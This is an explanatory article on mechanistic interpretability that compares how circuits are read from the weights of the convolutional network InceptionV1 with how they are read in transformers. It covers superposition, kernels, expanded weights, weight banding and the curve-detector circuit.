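# Reading neural network circuits from weights: convolution compared with attention

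## Weights, activations and circuits

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that explains what a neural network does by examining the computation inside it. A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, into an output through a long series of simple arithmetic steps. Engineers choose the steps, but training sets the weights, the numbers used in those steps, by adjusting them over many examples. Anyone with access to a trained network can inspect every calculation and still not know why it labels one picture a dog and another a fox.

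Beginning in 2020, researchers at OpenAI and their collaborators explained parts of an image-recognition network by examining its weights directly. The network was convolutional, meaning that it applied the same small grids of weights at every position of an image. Most large AI systems today are transformers, which use a mechanism called attention to compute, for each input, how strongly one position affects another. Researchers had to rework their methods for reading weights to suit transformers, and much of their work on these networks relies instead on recording what happens inside them on chosen inputs. This might be because weights are readable in a network that uses convolution but not in one that uses attention. Judging that explanation requires knowing what a reader of weights needs, and this section defines the terms needed to explain that.

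### One layer, step by step

A network consists of layers, and a layer consists of neurons. Each neuron takes in numbers from the layer before, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a non-linear step. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, describe every neuron of the image network they studied in this way. Their non-linear step is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero:

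y = ReLU(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

Here the x's are the outputs of earlier neurons, the w's are the weights, and b is a constant that training also sets. Without the ReLU, two consecutive layers would amount to multiplication by one table of weights, so a deep network could do no more than a shallow one. The ReLU also makes a deep network hard to follow, because a neuron's effect on another two layers later depends on which neurons in between are above zero.

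Suppose a neuron has three inputs, with weights of 2, −1 and 0.5 and no constant, and the network processes two photographs.

| | From unit A | From unit B | From unit C | Sum | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 2 | −1 | 0.5 | | |
| Activations, photo 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 | | |
| Attributions, photo 1 | 2 | −3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Activations, photo 2 | 1 | 5 | 4 | | |
| Attributions, photo 2 | 2 | −5 | 2 | −1 | 0 |

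The weights are the same for both photographs. An activation is the value a unit takes on a particular input, so B has an activation of 3 on the first photograph and 5 on the second. An attribution is one unit's effect on another on a particular input. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) calculates it as the source unit's activation multiplied by the weight. In a language model, this requires holding some of the non-linear parts, including attention, at the values they took on that prompt.

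If B is inactive on a third photograph, its attribution is zero, however large its weight. The weight therefore gives the effect B would have whenever it is active, while the attribution gives its effect on one particular input. Neither is enough to determine whether that effect reaches the next layer. On the second photograph, A raises the sum by 2, but the neuron's output stays at zero, so the increase isn't passed on.

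### Features, circuits and neurons with several meanings

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as a curve at a certain angle or the head of a dog. Olah and colleagues identify features with directions, which are weighted combinations of the neurons in a layer, and in practice often with single neurons. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) use a stricter definition in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*. A feature's activation must predict the presence of a concept, and turning the feature up or down must change the network's behavior accordingly. This definition excludes a neuron that tends to be active when dogs are in view but has no such effect on behavior.

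Olah and colleagues define a circuit as a set of features and the weighted connections between them. Including the weights makes claims about a circuit testable, since a person who understands the circuit should be able to predict what editing its weights will change. Researchers have since used the term more loosely. Barez and colleagues use it for a part of the network's computation whose connections stand for any flow of information, and a common way to find such a circuit is to search for the smallest set of components that reproduces a behavior on a set of prompts. A researcher can do that without looking at the weights. Many published "circuits" in language models are therefore not evidence that anyone has read the models' weights, and the older definition is the useful one for comparing convolution with attention.

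Naming each neuron and then reading the weights between them is difficult when neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. Olah and colleagues give the example of a neuron that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Images that they optimized to excite the neuron contained whiskers and eyes, furry legs, and shiny car fronts as separate things, so it was not responding to some subtle likeness between cats and cars. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another neuron with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 connections that can't be considered individually. Training may have made the weight large because of one pair of meanings, but the same weight also applies to the other 24.

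The leading explanation of such neurons is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons or dimensions. Olah and colleagues found an example while tracing how their network detects cars. One layer contained a neuron that detected cars cleanly, from windows above and wheels below. The next layer had no such neuron and spread the car feature over several neurons that mainly detected dogs. As long as cars and dogs rarely appear together, later layers can tell them apart, and the network needs one fewer neuron.

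Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, produced the effect deliberately by training very small networks to compress five artificial features into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important at right angles to each other and dropped the other three. When the features were rare, it kept more than two, in overlapping directions. When directions overlap, one active feature looks like a slight activation of others, an error that Elhage and colleagues call interference. Interference does little harm if the features are seldom active together and a step like the ReLU removes small errors. Allowing slight overlap also makes room for many more features, because a space of n dimensions has only n directions at exact right angles, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions it can hold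 grows exponentially with n.

Polysemanticity is an observed property of neurons, and superposition is a hypothesis about its cause. Both matter much more in some networks than in others. Elhage and colleagues report that many neurons in the early layers of the image network correspond to clean features, but that such neurons seem rare in large language models. According to the LessWrong post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, GPT-4 could write short explanations that captured more than half the variance for only 5,203 of the roughly 307,000 neurons in GPT-2, an earlier language model. That is under 2%, though a low score may also reflect the limits of short explanations or of GPT-4.

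### InceptionV1 and the transformer

The image network is InceptionV1, also known as GoogLeNet, which won the classification task of the 2014 ImageNet competition. *Going Deeper with Convolutions* (2014) introduced the network, which has 22 layers with weights and a ReLU after every convolution. Each layer runs a set of detectors, called channels, at every position of the image, so its activations form a block with two position dimensions and one channel dimension. In the layer that interpretability researchers call mixed3a, the block measures 28 by 28 by 256. That makes about 200,000 activations but only 256 different detectors, because all 784 positions share the same weights. Cammarata, Carter and colleagues (2020), in *Thread: Circuits*, count each detector as one neuron and put InceptionV1 at around 10,000 neurons, few enough for a group of people to go through one by one. A small grid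 of weights, the kernel, connects one channel to another, with one weight for each relative position.

A transformer language model predicts how a text continues. It cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a vector, or list of numbers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, treat everything that follows as additions to this vector. The running sum, one per token, is the residual stream. It may have a few hundred dimensions in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one. Each layer makes two additions to the stream h:

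h′ = h + Attention(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

The MLP, or multi-layer perceptron, consists of ordinary neurons, with weighted sums before and after a non-linear step. It processes each token separately, using the same weights. Only attention moves information between tokens. An attention layer contains several parallel heads. Each head computes an attention pattern, a table of how much every position draws on every other. One product of the head's weight matrices, QK, determines which positions it draws on, and another, OV, determines what information it moves. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the stream into a score for every possible next token.

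Both kinds of network reuse their weights at every position, but they connect positions differently. In InceptionV1, the strength of a connection between two positions is a weight that a researcher can look up, whereas in a transformer it is partly an activation, which the network computes only when it processes a text.

### The case for reading weights

Weights do not change from one input to the next, so an explanation based on them could hold for every input. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) contrast this kind of global analysis with explanations of why a model behaved as it did on one example, and argue that the most ambitious form of mechanistic interpretability needs the global kind. This matters for safety because a correct account of a model's behavior on a hundred prompts gives limited reassurance about what it might do in an unforeseen situation.

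There are also practical reasons to study weights. *From Weights to Concepts* (Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues, 2026) analyzes weights alone, because methods that rely on activations need a large dataset to produce them, and any bias in the dataset passes into the explanation. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026) starts from the finding that one component can have different functions on different kinds of input, so a study of a single task may find only one of them. The paper tests whether a short description can cover all the inputs on which removing a given weight changes the model's predictions. In transformers trained so that most weights were zero, a short description was enough for 12 to 31% of weights.

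However, a reader cannot tell from a weight alone whether the network ever uses it. Ameisen and colleagues found that features can have strong connections in the weights but never be active together on real text. Researchers call such connections interference weights when they are useless or harmful to the model's behavior, and they are a large part of why transformers are hard to read. A description based on weights could hold on all inputs, but it would describe how units would affect each other, and a reader would still need some way to know which of those effects occur.

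### Three obstacles

In *Visualizing Weights*, Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) compare a network's weights to a compiled program, which has machine instructions but no source code. They were surprised that researchers so rarely looked at weights. Neuroscientists work hard to map which neurons in a brain connect, and would still not know how strong the connections are, whereas people who study artificial networks already have every connection strength. Researchers did look at the first layer of image networks, whose weights connect directly to the red, green and blue values of pixels and so can be understood as small images. Voss and colleagues identified three obstacles to understanding the weights of later layers.

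To interpret a weight, one has to know what the units at both ends respond to. An engineer reverse engineering a compiled program has a similar problem with the values in the machine's registers, and solves it by naming them. For neurons, Voss and colleagues use feature visualization, which searches for an image that strongly excites a neuron and uses that image in place of a name. This works less well for a polysemantic neuron, because no single image shows everything it responds to. The problem is more fundamental in a transformer's residual stream, where individual coordinates have no special reason to be meaningful. Elhage and colleagues (2021) observe that one could rotate the stream, and every matrix that touches it, without changing the model's behavior. A reader therefore has to find meaningful directions by other means.

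Many important connections are indirect. Two neurons with a clear relationship may be several layers apart, in which case no single entry in a weight table describes it. Voss and colleagues multiply the tables in between, ignoring the non-linear steps, to get what they call expanded weights. If an early neuron excites a later one in some images and inhibits it in others, the two effects can cancel in the product, and the neurons wrongly look unconnected. The same operation is cleaner in one respect in a transformer, because layers only add to the residual stream. Multiplying the output weights of one layer by the input weights of a later one therefore gives the direct connection between them, apart from a rescaling step that most models include. Elhage and colleagues (2021) call these products virtual weights. But every layer has such a connection to every later layer, and the paths that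 pass through attention also depend on the attention pattern.

The remaining difficulty is that there are so many weights. Voss and colleagues mostly look at the largest ones. They acknowledge that they leave a long tail of small weights unexamined and do not know how much of the network's behavior it explains. The tail grows quickly when researchers replace neurons with features and write out every connection. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* describes a one-layer transformer that has only 2.9 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, but about 331 million virtual weights.

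All three obstacles arose in InceptionV1, which has no attention. Attention adds another difficulty because part of what connects two positions is missing from the weights, and Elhage and colleagues (2021) say that attention heads raise problems that did not arise in the work on InceptionV1. Yet when they set out to read transformers, they removed the MLP layers and kept the attention, partly because they had had "much less success in understanding MLP layers so far". MLP layers are the part of a transformer that most resembles an ordinary layer of neurons. InceptionV1 and a language model also differ in size, training data and how heavily they rely on superposition, and any of these differences could explain some of the difficulty. Which properties of a network allow people to read its weights, and does attention remove them?

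## How convolution turns connections into small weight patterns

Convolution restricts an ordinary layer of neurons in two ways. Each output position depends only on nearby input positions (locality), and every output position uses the same weights (weight sharing). Together, these restrictions reduce the connections between two channels to at most a few dozen numbers, which a person can view as a small picture.

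### The convolution formula

Dive into Deep Learning's *From Fully Connected Layers to Convolutions*, part of an online textbook, gives the output of a convolutional layer, before the non-linear step, as:

H(o, i, j) = u(o) + Σ K(o, c, a, b) · X(c, i + a, j + b)

Here X(c, i, j) is the activation of input channel c at row i and column j, H(o, i, j) is the sum for output channel o at the same place, and u(o) is a constant. The sum runs over all input channels c and over the offsets a and b, which go from −2 to 2 in a 5×5 kernel. The weights K depend on the two channels and the offset. They have no i or j in them, so they are the same wherever in the image the calculation takes place. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, write this condition as an equality between weights:

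W[(x₁, y₁, c) → (x₂, y₂, o)] = W[(x₁ + Δx, y₁ + Δy, c) → (x₂ + Δx, y₂ + Δy, o)]

In a convolution, the weight between two neurons does not change if both move by the same distance in the same direction. Attention also takes weighted sums over positions but does not meet this condition.

For a given pair of channels, K varies only with a and b, and the resulting grid of weights is the kernel. The formula is strictly a cross-correlation, because convolution in mathematics flips the kernel first. Deep learning software leaves out the flip, which makes kernels easier to read because the top-left weight applies to the input position above and to the left.

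Suppose an input channel is active on fine texture and a 3×3 kernel connects it to an output channel. The kernel is on the left below, and the input channel's activations over a small patch are on the right.

```
   kernel              activations

 1   0  −1          3   4   1   0   0
 2   0  −2          4   4   1   0   0
 1   0  −1          4   3   0   0   0
```

When the kernel is centered on the patch, its left column covers the activations 4, 4 and 3 and contributes 1×4 + 2×4 + 1×3 = 15. Its right column covers three zeros, so the total is 15. One step left of center, the total is 15 − 3 = 12, and one step right of center it is 3. The output is highest where the texture stops. If the texture covered the whole patch evenly, the two sides would cancel. If it lay only on the right, the total would be negative, and the ReLU would set it to zero unless other input channels added enough to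 make it positive.

Anyone who knew what the input channel detects could have predicted all of this from the kernel, which is positive on the left and negative on the right. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) describes weights much like these in InceptionV1, including the 1-2-1 pattern in each column. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues read kernels the same way in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025). They examined a convolutional network that plays the box-pushing game Sokoban and found kernels that encode the change in position from each move.

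### Locality and sharing have different effects

On the 28×28 grid of mixed3a, two channels could have 784 × 784 = 614,656 connections between them. The number of independent weights depends on which restrictions apply.

| | Separate weights at each position | Shared weights |
|---|---|---|
| Input from the whole grid | 614,656 | 3,025 |
| Input from a 5×5 window | 19,600 | 25 |

With sharing alone, there is one weight for each possible offset. Offsets run from −27 to 27 along each axis, so there are 55 × 55 = 3,025 weights. With locality alone, each of the 784 positions has its own 25 weights, for a total of 19,600, or 17,956 without the weights that would reach past the edge of the grid.

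Sharing follows from translation equivariance, the requirement that shifting the input shifts the output by the same amount. *Dive into Deep Learning* proves this by giving a layer an input that is zero except for a single 1. The output consists of the weights leading out of that position, plus the constant. Moving the 1 one step to the right must move the output one step to the right, so the weights leading out of the new position must match those of the old one. The same argument applies to every other position. Weiler's *Convolutional networks & translation equivariance* adds that sharing also implies equivariance, and that locality is an independent design choice.

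Locality and weight sharing also help training in different ways. Lahoti, Karp and colleagues (2024), in *Role of Locality and Weight Sharing in Image-Based Tasks*, invented a task in which an image consists of k patches of d numbers each. One randomly chosen patch contains a signal that determines the right answer, and the rest contain noise. They proved that, with training methods such as gradient descent, a fully connected network needs at least on the order of k²d examples. A locally connected network, which has locality without sharing, needs between about kd and k(k + d), and a convolutional network needs about k + d. If k and d are both 100, these come to a million, 10,000 to 20,000, and 200 examples, ignoring constants and logarithms. The fully connected network has to find the patches and learn the signal separately in each one. Locality removes the need to find the patches, and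 sharing lets the network learn the signal once for all of them.

Weight sharing and locality also reduce the work of reading the trained weights. Without sharing, every pair of channels in mixed3a would have 784 grids to read, even if they were all nearly alike. Without locality, each pair would still have only one grid, but it would measure 55 by 55. Sharing therefore does more than locality to make the job feasible. Olah and colleagues note that a fully connected network trained on images learns the same edge detectors repeatedly at different positions. InceptionV1 has one neuron per feature, whereas a brain has tens of thousands of translated copies, and they consider this a key reason that anyone could hope to understand the network systematically.

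In practice, a network with shared weights does not treat all positions exactly alike. InceptionV1 halves the resolution of its grid three times before mixed3a, so only shifts by a multiple of 8 pixels move the activations there by a whole number of positions. Positions near the edge also differ, because convolutional networks usually surround the grid with zeros so that kernels can extend past it, and the network can use these zeros to detect the edge. *On Translation Invariance in CNNs* (2020) tests a network that applies a single 5×5 kernel and then keeps only the largest value anywhere on the grid. The network learned to tell perfectly where in an image a patch was, because training can produce a kernel whose response falls outside the image when the patch is close to one side. A 5×5 kernel overlaps the zeros at 208 of the 784 positions on a 28×28 grid, and at 40 of the 49 positions on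 the 7×7 grid at the end of InceptionV1.

### Choosing the kernels

In *Visualizing Weights*, Voss and colleagues treat the weights between two layers as a four-dimensional array: horizontal offset, vertical offset, input channel and output channel. Choosing a neuron to explain fixes the output channel and leaves one kernel per input channel. Mixed3a receives 192 channels, so a neuron with a 5×5 kernel for each would have 192 × 25 = 4,800 weights.

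The reader then keeps the input channels with the largest weights. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1*, rank channels by the L2 norm of their kernels, which is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. For each neuron in the first five layers, they also let readers view its 50 strongest connections to the previous and next layers, so that readers can check for cherry-picking.

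This leaves the long tail of small weights unread. Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez (2022), in *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs*, asked what justifies ignoring these weights and tested the consequences in InceptionV1 and several other image classifiers. For 60 random channels in each network, they scored every kernel leading to the channel through all earlier layers. They then deleted the low-scoring kernels and measured how closely the channel's activations on 2,000 images still followed the originals. One score was the average size of a kernel's weights. Three others used gradients to estimate how much the channel's output would change if the kernel's contribution changed.

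The gradient scores preserved the channels better than weight size did. One reason is that a kernel several layers back can be large but feed into a channel only weakly connected to the target. This puts weight size at a greater disadvantage in this test than in the work of Voss and colleagues, who mostly compare weights between neighboring layers. But the gradient scores depend on a set of images, so the better method for choosing which weights to read relied partly on activations.

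The smaller kernels matter much more for some neurons than for others. In AlexNet, an influential image classifier from 2012, Hamblin and colleagues found a channel with 12,864 kernels leading to it and could reproduce its activations closely with only 13 of them. A diagram of all 13 kernels fits on part of a page. Other channels lost their original behavior quickly as the number of kernels fell. A reader can't tell from a dozen large kernels alone which kind of neuron they belong to.

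### Labeling both ends

The Circuits researchers label each channel with its feature visualization, but they do not claim in *An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1* that the image captures everything a neuron does.

Such a label can be wrong. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) added a small circuit to InceptionV1 that distinguishes photographs from synthetic images. With this circuit, a unit that responded to photographs of feathers could have a feature visualization of a donut or the Mona Lisa. Scrambling the visualizations of the entire last layer reduced the network's accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

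Nobody had tampered with the network that the Circuits researchers studied, so what Geirhos and colleagues found in ordinary networks is more relevant. They found that a feature visualization and natural images of the same class activate largely different units on their way through a network. A picture that strongly activates a dog detector may therefore do so through connections that photographs of dogs hardly use. If so, a label based on that picture could lead a reader to misjudge which kernels matter for real images.

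The best protection against a wrong label is to check it against other evidence. For the high-low frequency detectors, the researchers also collected the photographs that excited each neuron most and measured its response to artificial patterns varied step by step. These checks make the labels much more credible, but they require running the network, so even in InceptionV1 people did not rely on the weights alone.

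### Laying the kernels side by side

Once the neurons at both ends of each kernel are labeled, the reader can compare a neuron's strongest kernels side by side. For a family of neurons, such as curve detectors at different angles, a grid of kernels shows the same pattern rotated from one neuron to the next, so one explanation covers them all. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) understood the curve detectors' weights well enough to write a working substitute by hand.

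One can also take the weights from all input channels at a single offset and make a feature visualization of that combination. Doing this at each offset for a car detector produces a small map with windows in the upper cells and wheels in the lower ones. For polysemantic neurons, this method has the same weakness as any other feature visualization.

A 1×1 convolution has no spatial pattern to look at, because it has only one weight for each pair of channels. InceptionV1 uses 1×1 convolutions for all of an early layer, conv2d1, and for 64 of the 256 channels in mixed3a. *An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1* still explains some neurons in conv2d1 from their weights. Each of these neurons responds to an edge at a certain angle, whichever side is dark and almost regardless of its exact position. Their inputs include Gabor filters, simple edge detectors that each respond to only one arrangement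 of light and dark. Positive weights connect each neuron to several filters at similar angles, including pairs that detect the same edge with light and dark swapped.

That explanation needed only the signs of the weights and the labels at both ends. The weights in a transformer's MLP layers also have no spatial pattern, but since the explanation didn't need one, its absence is probably not the main reason they have been so hard to read. The lack of clean labels seems more important.

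### Compressing many kernels into a few factors

The kernels leading into a neuron often repeat the same few patterns. To take advantage of this, Voss and colleagues use non-negative matrix factorization, or NMF, which approximates a large table of numbers as the sum of a few simpler ones. Applied to kernels, it gives:

K(o, c, a, b) ≈ Σ Sₖ(o, a, b) · Fₖ(c), with every Fₖ(c) ≥ 0

Each factor k consists of a mixture of input channels, Fₖ, and a spatial pattern, Sₖ, that the whole mixture shares. Researchers call this version one-sided because only the mixture has to be non-negative. The spatial pattern can contain negative numbers where the mixture inhibits the neuron.

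The clearest example is the high-low frequency detectors, neurons in mixed3a that respond to fine texture on one side and smooth or coarse texture on the other. When the researchers factorized the weights of six of them together, they obtained two mixtures of input channels. Feature visualization showed generic fine texture for one mixture and coarse texture for the other. Where one mixture excites a detector, the other inhibits it, and the boundary between these regions has a different angle in each neuron. With 3×3 kernels and 192 input channels, the six neurons have 10,368 weights, whereas the two-factor version has only 492 numbers.

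NMF is also a quick way to look over a layer. With three factors, shown as the red, green and blue channels of an image, a neuron's stack of kernels becomes one small color picture. The picture shows whether training has produced an orderly spatial structure, but it doesn't explain what the neuron does.

A factorization can also leave out details about individual neurons. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* mentions an input neuron, number 181 in conv2d2, that detects a contrast between textures and so already has its own spatial structure. In the factorization, it is simply part of the fine-texture mixture. At least one detector seems to use it this way, but a reader could not tell from the factors alone that the neuron is unusual.

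More seriously, a factor can be polysemantic. Boundary detectors, which find the borders between objects, take input from neurons that respond to fine texture on the left and from neurons that respond to it on the right. Basic NMF puts both groups into one factor, and a reader who gave that factor a single name would miss that it contains opposites. A factor also has no ReLU of its own, because ReLU applies to individual neurons and not to mixtures of them. And if each neuron has its own set of factors, the explanations of different neurons can't be combined until someone translates them back into channels.

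### Expanded weights across bottleneck layers

InceptionV1 rarely applies large kernels directly to all of a layer's channels, because that would take too much computation. In the 5×5 branch of mixed3a, a 1×1 convolution first reduces the 192 input channels to 16, forming a narrow layer called a bottleneck, and 5×5 kernels then connect those 16 channels to 32 output channels. According to the dimensions in *Going Deeper with Convolutions*, this takes 15,872 weights, compared with 153,600 for direct 5×5 connections.

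The reduction cuts the computation the network needs but makes the network harder to read. Voss and colleagues find that channels in a bottleneck are often polysemantic, since so much information has to pass through so few of them. *Going Deeper with Convolutions*, the earlier paper by the network's designers, notes that compressed information is also harder to model, so the network compresses it only where the computation would otherwise grow too large.

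Instead of labeling the 16 middle channels, a reader can skip them by calculating expanded weights. If K₁ contains the 1×1 weights and K₂ the 5×5 kernels, the expanded kernel from input channel c to output channel o is:

E(o, c, a, b) = Σ K₂(o, m, a, b) · K₁(m, c), summed over the middle channels m

For example, if channel c connects to two middle channels with weights of 2 and −1, and the kernels from those channels to channel o are P and Q, the expanded kernel from c to o is 2P − Q. The network's design partly justifies combining the weights this way. *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* (2015) describes a reduction followed by a larger convolution as a special case of splitting one convolution into two, and expanded weights recombine them.

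All 192 expanded kernels leading to a neuron in this branch are mixtures of the same 16 patterns. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* acknowledges that a bottleneck of this kind may partly explain why two factors fit the high-low frequency detectors so well. But the researchers found similar factors in networks without the bottleneck, so it cannot be the whole reason.

Expanded weights can also show what several layers do together. Neuron 208 in mixed3b, for example, takes its strongest input from neurons that compare black and white with color. Its purpose is unclear from these direct weights, but the expanded weights from one layer further back show that it responds when color is missing from the center of its field of view.

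However, every reduction in InceptionV1 ends with a ReLU, which the multiplication leaves out. Voss and colleagues usually compute expanded weights as gradients, after removing each non-linear operation or replacing it with the nearest linear one. The result is the effect one neuron would have on another if all the neurons in between were active, but many of them are inactive on a real image.

Boundary detectors show how misleading this can be. In a simplified version, let h₁ be the amount of fine texture to the left of a point and h₂ the amount to the right. Neuron A responds to fine texture on the left, neuron B responds to it on the right, and the boundary detector C adds the two:

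A = ReLU(h₁ − h₂)

B = ReLU(h₂ − h₁)

C = A + B

| Image | h₁ | h₂ | A | B | C | Effect on C of raising h₁ by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine texture on the left | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 | +1 |
| Fine texture on the right | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | −1 |

Without the ReLUs, C would equal (h₁ − h₂) + (h₂ − h₁), which is always zero. Judging by the expanded weights alone, fine texture would have no effect on C, but C responds strongly to both images. The same thing happens in InceptionV1. Neuron 89 in conv2d2 strongly influences the high-low frequency detectors that feed into a boundary detector in mixed3b, but its expanded weights to the boundary detector are close to zero.

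The weights in the example are fixed, but the effective connection from h₁ to C is +1 on one image and −1 on the other. Effective connections can therefore vary with the input in convolutional networks as well as in attention. Convolution still keeps the connections between neighboring layers fixed, so a reader can study those one pair of layers at a time.

Voss and colleagues suggest several remedies for cancellation. A researcher can calculate the gradient for a single image, sort the gradients from many images into a few typical cases, or look for the strongest excitatory effect one neuron could have on another. The first two require running the network on examples.

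Over longer distances, expanded weights tend to form smooth, rounded shapes that Voss and colleagues compare to pictures of electron orbitals. They say they don't know how to interpret this smoothness.

### Weight banding

Another pattern appears in the last convolutional layers of many image classifiers. When researchers use NMF to turn each neuron's weights into a color picture, almost every picture consists of horizontal stripes. Petrov, Voss and colleagues (2021) report in *Weight Banding* that one of them found the stripes by accident and thought they were a bug.

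The stripes mean that the weights depend strongly on relative vertical position but hardly at all on horizontal position. They occur in networks that end with global average pooling, which *Network In Network* (2013) introduced to replace the large fully connected layers at the end of earlier networks. The operation averages each channel over the whole grid, so in InceptionV1 a 7 × 7 × 1,024 block of activations becomes a list of 1,024 numbers. *Network In Network* points out that summing out spatial information in this way makes the network less sensitive to where an object is. Petrov and colleagues suspect that banding is a way of preserving some of that information. If a channel responds only when one feature lies above another, the average still records that the arrangement occurred.

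They tested this idea by training a simplified network under different conditions. When they rotated all the images by 90 degrees, the bands became vertical, so the bands must come from the images, not a numerical fault. Photographs usually have a consistent top and bottom, which would make vertical position more informative than horizontal. When they removed the global pooling, so that the final layer could treat every position differently, the bands disappeared. AlexNet, which has no global average pooling, has no bands either.

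Two results fit this explanation less well. When the researchers averaged only along each row, which preserves vertical position, they were surprised that the bands vanished from the last layer but were clearly visible in the one before it. They also retrained three networks without the final pooling, and the bands disappeared from InceptionV1 and ResNet50 but stayed in VGG19. The kind of pooling evidently affects banding, but it can't be the only cause.

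Later work supports the broader idea that channels can preserve information about position through averaging. In *Global Pooling, More than Meets the Eye*, Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021) placed a small picture in one cell of a grid and trained a network to identify the cell from its pooled output. The network was right 100% of the time. When they shuffled the channels after pooling, accuracy at identifying the cell fell to 21% on a 7×7 grid with zeros around the image, while accuracy at recognizing the object fell only from 82% to 70%. Because they trained these networks specifically to report position, the experiment shows that pooled channels can encode it, but doesn't establish that an ordinary classifier does so using bands.

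The bands are visible in a plot of the weights, and a simple change to the training images rotates them by 90 degrees. But the bands reveal little about what an individual neuron detects, because nearly all the neurons in the layer have them. Petrov and colleagues could not say whether banding is good or bad for a network. It encodes something useful about images, but if spatial information could reach the output more efficiently, the channels might represent relationships between features instead.

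## Circuits read from InceptionV1 and other convolutional networks

Weight banding is a property of a whole layer, so the Circuits researchers had to follow a neuron's own kernels to learn what it computes. They did this most thoroughly for ten curve detectors in mixed3b, the layer after mixed3a. All ten respond to curved lines and edges with a radius of around 60 pixels, and each is most sensitive to a different orientation. Curves interested Olah and colleagues because they fall between features that most researchers accept, such as edges, and features that many doubt, such as ears and faces.

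### The curve circuit

The circuit spans several layers. Gabor filters feed rough line detectors, which feed cleaner line detectors and early curve detectors, and these feed the ten neurons in mixed3b. The last step is the easiest to show. Mixed3a has its own, less selective curve detectors, and a 5×5 kernel connects each of them to each of the full ones. The kernels that Olah and colleagues present are expanded weights, so they skip a bottleneck and leave out one ReLU. In simplified form, two of the kernels leading to a detector of arch-shaped curves look like this:

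```
 from an early detector      from an early detector
 of the same orientation     of the opposite orientation

    0  0  0  0  0               0  0  0  0  0
    0  +  +  +  0               0  −  −  −  0
    +  0  0  0  +               −  0  0  0  −
    0  0  0  0  0               0  0  0  0  0
    0  0  0  0  0               0  0  0  0  0
```

The positive weights in the left-hand kernel trace the curve. At each point along it, an early detector provides evidence that a short piece of the right curve is there, and the full detector adds up this evidence. If the early detector's orientation differs slightly from the full detector's, the positive weights are often stronger toward the end of the arc that the early detector matches better.

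The right-hand kernel has negative weights along the same arc. A curve turned by 180 degrees runs in the same direction at its midpoint but bends the other way, and the early detectors respond strongly to their own curves and weakly to these opposite ones. Suppose one early detector has an activation of 10 on an arch and 2 on an upside-down arch, and a second has activations of 2 and 10. With weights of 1 on the first and −1 on the second, the sum is 10 − 2 = 8 for the arch and 2 − 10 = −8 for the upside-down arch, and the ReLU sets the negative sum to zero. Inhibition like this would explain why the detectors in mixed3b no longer respond to opposite curves.

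When a curve detector is rotated by 90 degrees, its kernels show the same two patterns rotated by 90 degrees, and they connect it to early detectors rotated by the same amount. Many smaller weights connect the curve detectors to other features. Olah and colleagues saw no sign that these weights make the detectors respond to anything besides curves, but they did not work out what the weights do.

### Evidence that the neurons detect curves

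Reading this circuit depends on the labels being right, so the researchers tested them in several ways. For one of the ten neurons, number 379, a researcher sorted more than 800 pieces of photographs by hand into curves, imperfect curves, curves facing the wrong way and unrelated images, without seeing the neuron's activations. The strongest activations came almost entirely from curves, but the neuron is active on only about 11% of samples, and usually weakly. When the researchers weighted images by how much they activated the neuron, curves and imperfect curves made up 55% of the total. They attributed the other 45% to noise and to faint curves that the person sorting the images had missed. That is plausible, since tracing the activations back often revealed such curves, but 45% is a large share to explain this way.

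Drawn curves gave clearer results because the researchers could vary radius and orientation separately. Some simple drawings activated the neurons up to 24 standard deviations more than the average photograph did. The neurons also responded to sharp angles when one side lay along the preferred curve, and responded more strongly as the researchers rounded the corner. The drawings also exposed a weakness, because changes that a person could barely see sometimes shifted a neuron's activation by several standard deviations.

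To test whether the ten neurons were rotated versions of one another, the researchers gradually rotated photographs that activated one of them. As the first detector's activation fell, the activation of the detector for the next orientation rose.

The neurons' outgoing weights are further evidence that they detect curves. They feed neurons in later layers that detect circles, spirals and curved surfaces, and the kernels place each curve where it belongs in the larger shape. A neuron that detected something merely correlated with curves would be an unlikely input to all of these. This evidence is not entirely independent, because the labels on the later neurons come from the same methods as those on the curve detectors.

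### A hand-written replacement

The most demanding test was to rebuild the circuit from its description. Olah's *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs* describes a small Python program that filled in the weights for hundreds of neurons over five layers, ending in curve detectors. The person who set the network's roughly 50,000 parameters did not consult the originals. *Curve Circuits* reports that when researchers showed both networks drawn curves, the artificial neurons' activations approximated the original neurons' across a range of radii and orientations.

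The copy would probably have failed if the researchers had misunderstood an essential step, so its success shows that the algorithm they described is enough to detect clean curves. This success is weaker evidence that InceptionV1 uses only this algorithm, because different weights can produce similar activations on a limited set of drawings. The copy also handled changes in color and texture less well than the original. Some of the unexplained small weights may make the original more robust.

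### High-low frequency detectors

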